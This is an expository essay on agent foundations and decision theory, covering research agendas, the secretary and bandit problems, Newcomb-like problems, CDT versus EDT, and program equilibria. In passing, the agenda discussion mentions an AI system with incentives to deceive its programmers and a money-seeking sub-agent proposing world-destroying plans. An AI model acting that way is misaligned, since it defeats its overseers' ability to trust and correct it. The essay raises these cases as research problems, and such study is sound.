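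Some researchers prefer to start from curiosity. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treat their problems as an intellectual puzzle, partly because people who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises. Wyeth accepts curiosity as a guide to what to try next, but he thinks people often use it to excuse work that won't help. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who work on the whole subject at once, and thinks they should continue. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair judges the problems on his own list by whether a solution would plausibly help with the risks from AI and whether he could plausibly reach it with the mathematics he knows.

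For the second step, it helps to have some very different agents in mind. When a commenter on *We are confused about agency* listed possible agents, Wyeth accepted a nematode worm, an ant swarm, Amazon and a robot arm, but rejected evolution. A problem that a worm and a company share is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. For example, both have to decide when to give up on something, such as a patch of bacteria or a product that isn't selling. Altair also keeps a list of test cases for his definitions of optimisation, including a ball that rolls downhill and a cap that keeps water in a bottle. A good definition has to classify these sensibly too.

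Stating a problem means saying what the agent observes, what it can do and what counts as success. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses chess to show why this is useful. No computer can search the full tree of possible games, but it would be hard to trust a practical chess program without understanding chess as a tree to search. Edgar Allan Poe, who did not have the idea of searching a tree, argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

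The statement of a subproblem can mention other unsolved problems if it takes their answers as given. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it may be very hard to work out from the twin's program how likely the twin is to match the agent's choice. But if the statement includes that probability, evidential decision theory gives an answer.

### Two problems that can be solved alone

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews *n* candidates one at a time in random order. After each interview, she knows how the candidate compares with the earlier ones and must hire or reject the candidate on the spot. She wants the best of all *n*, and hiring even the second best counts as failure.

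With three candidates, hiring the first gives her a one in three chance. She does better to reject the first and then hire the next one who beats everyone so far. If nobody does, she is left with the last. There are six possible orders, where 1 is the best candidate:

| Order of candidates | She hires | Success? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | No |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | No |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | Yes |
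| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | No |

She succeeds in half of them. More generally, suppose she rejects the first *k* candidates automatically. The candidate in position *j* is the best overall with probability 1/*n*. She gets as far as that candidate only if the best of the *j* − 1 before them was among the first *k*, which has probability *k*/(*j* − 1). Adding up the positions after *k* gives

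P(success) = (k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

For *n* = 3 and *k* = 1 this is ⅓ × (1 + ½) = ½. For large *n* it is close to −x ln x, where *x* is the share of candidates she rejects automatically. This is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 37 percent, and her chance of success is then also about 37 percent, whether there are a thousand candidates or a million.

The assumptions remove almost everything else that an employer has to think about. She needs no prior over how good candidates tend to be, because only their order matters, and she doesn't have to guess what rival employers will do. But small changes can make the problem much harder. Suppose she sees each candidate's exact score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and wants the candidate she hires to rank as high as possible on average. The best rule then depends on every score she has seen so far, and nobody has found it in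 general.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms". At each step the agent pulls one arm, collects a reward and may learn something about that arm. It has to choose between the arm that looks best and arms it knows less about. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that this problem exhausted Allied scientists during the Second World War.

In the 1970s, John Gittins and his colleagues showed that the best policy needs only one number for each arm, its Gittins index, and always pulls the arm with the highest index. This index is the guaranteed payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment for ever and pulling the arm for as long as it likes before switching to the payment.

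For example, suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so that a payment of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. One arm always pays 0.6, so its index is 0.6. A new arm is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time, and one pull reveals which. If the guaranteed payment is λ per step, trying the new arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 9λ, because the agent either keeps a good arm or starts taking the payment one step late. Taking the payment from the start is worth 10λ. The two are equal when λ is about 0.91, which is therefore the new arm's index. Since this is higher than 0.6, the agent should try the new arm even though it pays only 0.5 on average, because one pull will show whether it is worth keeping.

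The index also saves a lot of computation. Ten arms with ten possible states each have ten billion possible states together, but the agent needs only 100 index values.

All this depends on one assumption that is easy to make without noticing, which is that unused arms stay exactly as they are. The agent can then come back to an arm later and lose only time. But if the arms are patients, those whom the doctor doesn't see today may get worse. How long a patient can wait now depends on how long the others will keep the doctor busy, so a number calculated from one patient alone no longer determines who should come first. In the 1990s Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that this "restless" version is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. That includes all the NP problems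 mentioned earlier. Whittle proposed an index for restless arms that often works well, but it doesn't always find the best policy.

### The lists that researchers have drawn up

The problems on agent researchers' lists are much less tidy. Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose topics for MIRI's 2014 agenda. They wanted topics that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that would help to make AI systems safe and not just capable, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. They called program verification (proving that a program does what it should) absolutely crucial, but left it out because plenty of people already worked on it. Computer vision is safe to delegate, because almost any AI system with poor vision would have reasons to improve it. But a system with incentives to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to work out how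 to remove those incentives. The agenda's later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, states the same four criteria in its introduction.

These are sensible criteria for deciding how to spend a researcher's time, but none of them covers whether a topic can be separated from the others. The table shows roughly how the agenda's topics match those in *Embedded Agency* and in Wyeth's essay.

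| Problem | Soares and Fallenstein | *Embedded Agency* | Wyeth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about a world that contains the agent | Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models | |
| Uncertainty about what follows from what you know | Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models | |
| Evaluating actions the agent won't take | Decision theory | Decision theory | |
| Relying on an agent more intelligent than yourself | Vingean reflection | Robust delegation | Trust |
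| Accepting correction | Corrigibility | Robust delegation | Corrigibility |
| Learning what people want | Value learning | Robust delegation | Communication, in part |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against it | | Subsystem alignment | |

*Embedded Agency* describes its problems as largely a reorganisation of the earlier agenda. Its clearest addition is subsystem alignment. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent could suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world.

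Wyeth's list is shorter because he picks only the confusions that seem relevant to AI safety. Under communication, he asks what it would mean to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read, and whether this is even possible. Under corrigibility, he asks what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He places both under trust, since communication is about people's trust in an AI system and corrigibility is about its trust in them. This makes his list closer to one problem with two parts than to three separate problems, though he finds the exact connection confusing.

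The overlap between the lists is weak evidence that these problems recur. Demski and Garrabrant say it is no coincidence, because both sets of problems came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. Wyeth also discussed the idea for his essay with Demski before writing it, and people who share a tradition tend to be confused by the same things.

Logical uncertainty is better evidence that researchers can work on one of these topics alone. An agent may not know whether a distant digit of pi is a 7, even though the answer follows from things it does know. MIRI reported a "major breakthrough" on this topic in July 2016, and Garrabrant and colleagues published it that September as logical induction. Their method sets prices for mathematical claims, as a betting market would, so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking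 a limited amount. It is a Dutch book argument in which the bookmakers also have limited computing time. But Wyeth, in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, doubts that it is needed for understanding real intelligent systems. Modern machine learning improves systems through many small adjustments, and he can't see how to adapt logical induction to work this way.

Soares and Fallenstein also considered that their work might turn out to be irrelevant. They answered that any work done in advance carries this risk, and that starting early is wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. That is a fair reason to start on something, but it applies equally to every open question about the foundations of intelligence, so it doesn't help choose between them.

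### The adaptive toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed a tradition of partial theories independently of these agendas. They think the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each working well in some environments and badly in others, and that no single method of inference suits every task.

One of these rules, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. For example, to judge which of two cities has more people, you might use cues such as whether each city is a capital, has a university or has a football team in the top league. You rank the cues by how often they are right when they distinguish between two cities. Then you go down the list, stop at the first cue on which these two cities differ, and choose the city it favours, ignoring the remaining cues.

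Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for giving every cue a weight. They used 20 data sets on subjects ranging from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They fitted each method to half of each data set and tested it on both halves.

| | Cues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
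| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fits the old data better but does worse on new data. Many of the data sets were small, so its weights partly reflected chance.

Ignoring the later cues is harmless when each cue outweighs all those after it combined. If the right weights for four yes-or-no cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three cues together can outweigh the first, and take-the-best will sometimes be wrong.

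The comparison wasn't entirely fair to regression, because the researchers reduced most cues to yes-or-no values, which discarded information that regression could have used. The toolbox also doesn't specify how to choose the right tool. People may learn this by trial and error, but that helps little in an unfamiliar environment. Even so, these results are useful evidence for partial theories, because anyone can check how well such a rule predicts.

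### How a choice goes wrong

A researcher may pick a problem that can't be separated from related problems. *Embedded Agency* calls its problems "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A world much bigger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which events count as the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen similarly doubts that anyone can study trust apart from minds.

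Entanglement between problems is easy to miss when the statement of one assumes the answer to another. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program still counts as a copy of an agent if it is written in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98 percent of the time. A decision theorist can set this question aside by assuming some probability that the two will act alike. But if most of the difficulty lies in finding that probability, the analysis leaves the hard part unsolved.

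Other problems exist only in the model. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5.

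To see why, call the claim about the two choices C. If C had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of C would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of C would make C true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if you can prove that a proof of a claim would make it true, you can prove the claim. The agent therefore finds a proof of C and takes the $5.

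People have no trouble taking the $10, but the problem isn't limited to agents that search for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that needn't search for proofs and nearly always turns left. It believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go badly too. Turning right therefore looks like a bad idea, and the agent keeps turning left. We can't tell from either example how often the problem would affect systems that people build.

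A problem can also depend on how a theorist divides up the agent. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits every possible observation equally well but divides the agent into significantly different parts. Suppose a shopper buys the first coat that seems good enough. One theorist might say she reasons perfectly but forgets the coats she has already seen, and another that she remembers them all but finds comparing them tiring. If both theories predict the same purchases, "How should someone with a poor memory shop?" may be a question about the first theorist's model rather than about the shopper. It is safer to state the problem in terms of what she sees, can do and wants.

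Finally, the assumption that isolates a problem may remove what made it difficult. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program modelled on evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program found a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have ruled out this solution, so it would have been useless for studying how a search process might surprise its designers.

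Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which Hutter built AIXI, involves a similar trade-off. Soares and Fallenstein admire how it specifies which environments are possible, how to weight them and how to score the agent, but point out that, like AIXI, it treats the agent as separate from its environment. An agent inside the world should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody has worked out which worlds those are or how to weight them. Assuming the agent is separate was a reasonable way to study prediction, but it removes the problem that an embedded agent faces.

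## How to analyse problems in which others predict the agent

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on something correlated with that choice. People, companies and programs all face such problems, because others try to predict what they will do. Nozick left open how the predictor works, but a formal statement of the problem should include this, because the best choice can depend on it.

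The analysis should also include what the agent knows about the predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions that a concrete case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. One that is easy to break by accident is that, once you take your own choice into account, nothing else you know should change how likely you think the prediction is to be right. Neal's example is a game show invented by Viger, Hefer and Viger, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. A contestant says that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she can work out that the predictor expects philosophy students to take both, and that the opaque box is empty. EDT and CDT then agree that she should take both boxes, so the case no longer tests either theory.

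### Prediction from a statistical correlate

The most ordinary way to predict people is to sort them into groups and assume each person will do what their group usually does. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food and reading. The predictor might use church lists, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80 percent of the time. You don't know which records it uses or what they suggest about you.

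Neal thinks you should take both boxes. If you knew exactly how your background was linked to the prediction, you would take the extra $1,000. This is true for every possible link, so it shouldn't matter that you don't know which one is real.

The philosopher John Pollock gave a simpler version, in which the predictor just checks which variant of a gene you have, and a test would tell you too. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that the test changes the problem. Before it, your choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't. This reply is consistent but has an odd consequence. Suppose that each variant is equally common, that 80 percent of people choose in line with their variant, and that asking for the test is no evidence about which one you have. An agent that follows EDT then has these options:

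- take one box without the test: 0.8 × 1,000,000 = $800,000
- take both boxes without the test: 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $201,000
- take the test and then both boxes: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $501,000

The agent would refuse a free test, and would even pay up to $299,000 to avoid one. Ahmed could say that the agent is right to avoid information that will lead it to make a choice it now expects to be worse. But the test can't change what is in the box, and many people will doubt that avoiding the test is worth so much.

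Neal also describes an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise in none of them. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 percent, and think these equally likely. If you consider yourself typical, then taking one box makes the probability of the higher share

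(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So under EDT, taking one box is again worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But the opaque box holds the same amount for everyone, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The main argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, therefore fails here.

Neal hopes people who see this will also take both boxes when the prediction is about them personally. They don't have to, since one-boxers are richer on average in that case. But anyone who relies on that argument can't also accept EDT's advice in the impersonal problem. Neal thinks voting in a large election and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma are more like the impersonal problem than the original one.

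### Prediction by simulation

Neal doubts that any method based on groups could be right 99.99 percent of the time. Some people's choices depend on details such as which memory comes to mind as they think, so predicting them would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious in the same way as the original, someone in front of the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation.

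This gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box, because the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the boxes and so determines what goes into the opaque one.

| | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
| --- | --- |
| You are the real participant | You lose $1,000 |
| You are the simulation | The real participant gains $1,000,000 |

If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500. Even a 0.1 percent chance of being the simulation makes one box about as good as two. Wyeth says he would take one box for this reason, not because he endorses EDT. If he knew he wasn't in a simulation, he would take both. He adds that the argument doesn't apply if the predictor reads his neurons directly without simulating him.

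The argument also assumes that the simulation cares about the real participant's money. If it cared only about itself, it would have nothing at stake, so you should choose as if you were real, and CDT would again favour taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the real participant and the simulation have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which it is. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences might conclude from their own that they are real. Neal would then treat the prediction like one based on groups.

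It is unclear whether anyone could simulate a person this well. Quantum physics doesn't allow an exact copy of an unknown physical state without disturbing the original, so the simulation would work only if copying the coarser features of the brain were enough. Computer programs are much easier to copy, though Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for a program is the same as for a person.

An imperfect simulator might run three simulations and go with the majority. Suppose that you and all your simulations take one box with probability *p*. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

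q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the expected payoff is 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*). Neal shows that the best value of *p* is about 0.99983, which brings eight cents more than always taking one box. If the transparent box held $100,000, the best value would be about 0.983 and the gain about $843. Randomising helps because one simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority, while a real participant who takes both keeps the extra money. The gain is tiny in the original problem, but it shows that you shouldn't assume that you and your simulations will always make the same choice.

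### Prediction by reading the program

A predictor that can read an agent's program may run it or only scan it for features that usually go with one-boxing, much as Neal's predictor looks at church lists. So saying that the predictor reads the source code doesn't fully describe its method.

Causal graphs are one way to make the difference explicit. An ordinary graph has a node for each variable, such as the act, the prediction and the contents of the box, and arrows to show what influences what. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds nodes for the mechanisms behind the variables, so that the agent's rule for choosing is separate from the act it produces. If the predictor runs the rule, there are arrows from the rule to both the act and the prediction. The decision theories evaluate an act in this graph in different ways:

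- Under CDT, you set the act by hand and leave the rule and the prediction alone.
- Under EDT, you condition on the act, which tells you something about the rule and therefore about the prediction.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), you set the output of the rule, and the act and the prediction both follow.

FDT recommends one box in this graph. But if the predictor knows only where you grew up, and your upbringing influenced your rule, then there is no arrow from the rule to the prediction, and FDT recommends both boxes. EDT still recommends one box if your act is evidence about your upbringing. So even people who have chosen FDT need to know how the predictor works.

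### Why CDT's advice reverses in Death in Damascus

In the case described earlier, Death predicts whether you will stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and waits for you there. If *q* is your probability that he is in Aleppo, then with the same payoffs as before, under CDT:

- staying is worth 1,100 − 1,000 × *q*
- going is worth 1,000 × *q*

Suppose Death is right 99 percent of the time, and you assign probability *c* to going. Then *q* = 0.99 × (1 − *c*) + 0.01 × *c*.

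| What you expect to do | *q* | Value of staying | Value of going | CDT's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 0.99 | 110 | 990 | Go |
| Go | 0.01 | 1,090 | 10 | Stay |

CDT's advice depends on *q*, and accepting the advice changes *q*. Your decision doesn't move Death, but it gives you new evidence about where he went. In Newcomb's problem, deciding to take both boxes also gives you evidence that the opaque box is empty. CDT's advice stays the same there, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability that the opaque box is empty.

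Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT's standard once you know you will make it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Neither staying nor going is ratifiable here.

You could keep adjusting your beliefs until the advice stops changing. This happens when *c* is about 0.45 and *q* is 0.55, which makes both cities worth 550. But you still have to be in one of the cities tomorrow, and as soon as you know which one, you will again expect to find Death there.

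If Death can't foresee the result of a fair coin, an agent who lets the coin decide gets 550 on average wherever Death is waiting, while one who predictably stays gets 110. Anyone stating such a problem formally therefore has to specify whether the agent can randomise and how the predictor responds. In Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated, since people often choose at random, for example in games.

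### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Defenders of CDT can say, as *On Functional Decision Theory* does, that Newcomb's problem rewards an irrational choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which this excuse is harder to make, because the agent can decline to take part without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer cannot randomise.

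At least one box must contain $3, because the seller never predicts that he will buy both. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one of them a probability of ½ or more. His choice can't affect what is inside, so under CDT that box is worth at least

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and he buys it. But the box he buys is full only when the seller was wrong, which happens 25 percent of the time, so on average he gets

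¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A thousand such buyers would lose about $250 between them. Each would agree with the seller as soon as he had paid, because he would then know which box he had chosen. An EDT agent takes this into account beforehand and buys nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast. He expects to lose $0.25, so he pays her. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

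### How defenders of CDT can reply

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a true follower of CDT this well. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often more predictable than this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost. The seller could predict a deterministic program perfectly if she had its source code.

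Random choice would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee the result, since he would then find the money at least half the time. But standard CDT never requires him to toss a coin. At most it permits this when both boxes look equally good, and the seller may be able to prevent a tie by adding a cent to one of them. If she can see him toss the coin, she can threaten to empty the boxes when he does. Neal makes a better version of this reply about a different problem, Newcomb insurance. He argues that when CDT's advice keeps reversing, deliberation itself can end up working like a random device. That may protect some people, but it doesn't protect a program that the seller can copy and run.

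Defenders can also say that CDT isn't meant for such cases, and that testing it on them is like testing a car underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this reply to satisfy few decision theorists, because the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's strength. But it is a good reply for someone who wants only partial theories, provided another theory covers agents whom others predict.

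Another option is to accept the losses, since many rational agents change their plans over time. A follower of CDT does so in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined the agent. But the plan changes then because the examination was the agent's last chance to influence the prediction. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so no such chance is lost between Monday and Tuesday. Dutch books also provide some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so it seems odd to rely on them for that purpose and ignore them in this case.

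Most of the remaining replies change the theory. If the buyer accepts only ratifiable choices, he has nothing left to choose. Even buying neither box isn't ratifiable, because once he knew he would buy nothing, he would think both boxes were probably full. If he instead follows on Tuesday the plan he would have made on Monday, he avoids the certain loss. But this doesn't help when there is only one offer, and it makes trivial events important. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. A plan made on Thursday would include taking one box, but without the peppermint decision, the agent would have no earlier decision at which to make a plan.

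The most promising repair is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He could consider several distributions, including one where the left box is probably empty and one where the right box is probably empty, and judge each purchase by its worst case. He would then buy nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism treats uncertainty in a similar way, and both approaches have the difficulty of choosing the distributions.

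Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case devastating for standard CDT, and for predictable agents that seems right. It doesn't follow that everyone should adopt EDT, because a predictor can exploit that too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that plays the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has read the agent's source code and found out whether there is a scandal. Suppose she sends a message that asks for $100 million, and says she would send it only in these cases:

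- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse

If her predictions are reliable, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. An agent that follows EDT would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. She can therefore send it the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 percent of the time. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent known to refuse would get the message only if there was a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

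An agent that chose its policy before any message arrived would see this and refuse. It would also buy neither of the seller's boxes if it took into account that she can predict its policy.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. As in the earlier example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

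This setting avoids much of the dispute between CDT and EDT. The other program reads yours, so your choice of program causally affects what the other one does. A follower of CDT can therefore have a causal reason to submit a cooperative program.

Tennenholtz's own solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this equilibrium is very fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions, the programs will defect against each other, even if both versions do the same thing.

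Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that looks at what its opponent does and ignores how the code is written. It has two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do whatever it does.

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. This would never end without the first instruction, which gives every level a probability ε of stopping. If ε is 0.05, there are 20 levels on average, and the chance of going beyond 100 is about 0.6 percent. The simulation at the deepest level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real programs. Two copies therefore always cooperate, although each level has only a 5 percent chance of cooperating without first running a simulation.

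An opponent can't profit from defecting. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 0.05, while one that always cooperates gets 2. If the opponent raises its probability of cooperating by p, it loses p and gains 2(1 − ε)p in expected payoff, so full cooperation is the best response as long as ε is below ½. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, though here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

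The method works even on programs that are hard to understand, such as large neural networks, because it only has to run them. Other programs cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will, which is difficult if nobody can prove much about the opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds can cooperate with each other. The main practical drawback of simulation is its running time, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers a defector's payoff from 1.1 to 1.02 but raises the average number of levels of simulation from 20 to 100.

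With three players, the simulation may never end. Each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the tenth generation would contain about 600 simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating the others. Otherwise, it simulates them with some numbers removed from the start of the sequence. Each simulation therefore has a lower count than the program that runs it, so the process must end.

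They proved that players using this method can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain all of these outcomes. The theorem is less helpful to a player deciding what to submit, because it allows so many equilibria. Mutual defection is still one of them, since a program that always defects is a best response to another that does the same.

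Real players rarely see each other's full source code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead give each player a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If the distribution identifies the opponent's program exactly, the game is Tennenholtz's. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players defect. In their experiments between these extremes, greater transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in a model where programs that earn more become more common. Cooperation therefore depends on how much a player can learn about the other.

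### What people and machines actually choose

The 2020 survey in which philosophers leaned towards two boxes didn't specify how the predictor works. If Neal is right that the answer depends on this, some respondents who seem to disagree may have imagined different predictors.

Other people don't seem to follow CDT consistently. In a 1992 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 3 percent of players cooperated when they knew that the other player had defected, and 16 percent when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, 37 percent cooperated. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something already settled. A defender of EDT could answer that the figures fit another explanation equally well, in which the players who didn't know were treating their own choice as evidence about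 the other's.

The result for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards, is clearer. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that if a learner that estimates the value of each action settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. For example, suppose that a learner nearly always takes one box but sometimes tries both, and that the predictor knows this tendency but can't foresee the individual trials. The million is nearly always there, so the trials bring $1,001,000, and the learner concludes that taking both is better. As it takes both more often, the predictor stops filling the box. The learner ends up with $1,000 each time and has no reason to change, because its occasional trials of one box now bring nothing. Bell and colleagues also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that some learners can't normally reach it and so never settle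 on a policy.

This depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it could predict every individual trial, taking one box would bring the million each time, and the same learner would come to prefer it. The learner's design also matters, as Aryal and colleagues showed with their infra-Bayesian learner.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and put them to many of the language models then available. The models' opinions varied a good deal, and those that did better on questions with uncontroversial answers tended to favour EDT.

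*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same answer to questions of this kind. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34 percent of the time. One question is whether two exact copies should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another is whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, should wear a sleep mask. The mask makes sense if she follows EDT, because once she has seen what is in the boxes, she will take both. Someone who follows EDT would refuse the gene test for the same reason. The main finding is that information about how similar the other player is can lead language models to cooperate, as evidential reasoning would suggest. But models are also trained on a lot of human writing about cooperation with similar people, so this doesn't show that they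 follow EDT.

By contrast, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that a comparison of language models in social dilemmas found that stronger reasoners defect more readily when they play only once. This is compatible with the 2024 finding, because EDT also recommends defecting against a player whose choice has little to do with your own. It may also be that the models' stated views have little influence on how they play.

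Programs that read each other's code have had mixed success. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents safely instead. Language models may be changing this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote the programs, and some of these analysed the opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it.

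## How to analyse commitments the agent never made

An agent that plans ahead can avoid many of the losses that predictors cause, but no agent can plan for every predictor it might meet. Some decision theorists think an agent should also keep every commitment it would have made earlier if it had thought of it. This idea gives an attractive answer to the problem that made it popular, but it causes serious trouble as a rule for every problem.

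### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an encounter with Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

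Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

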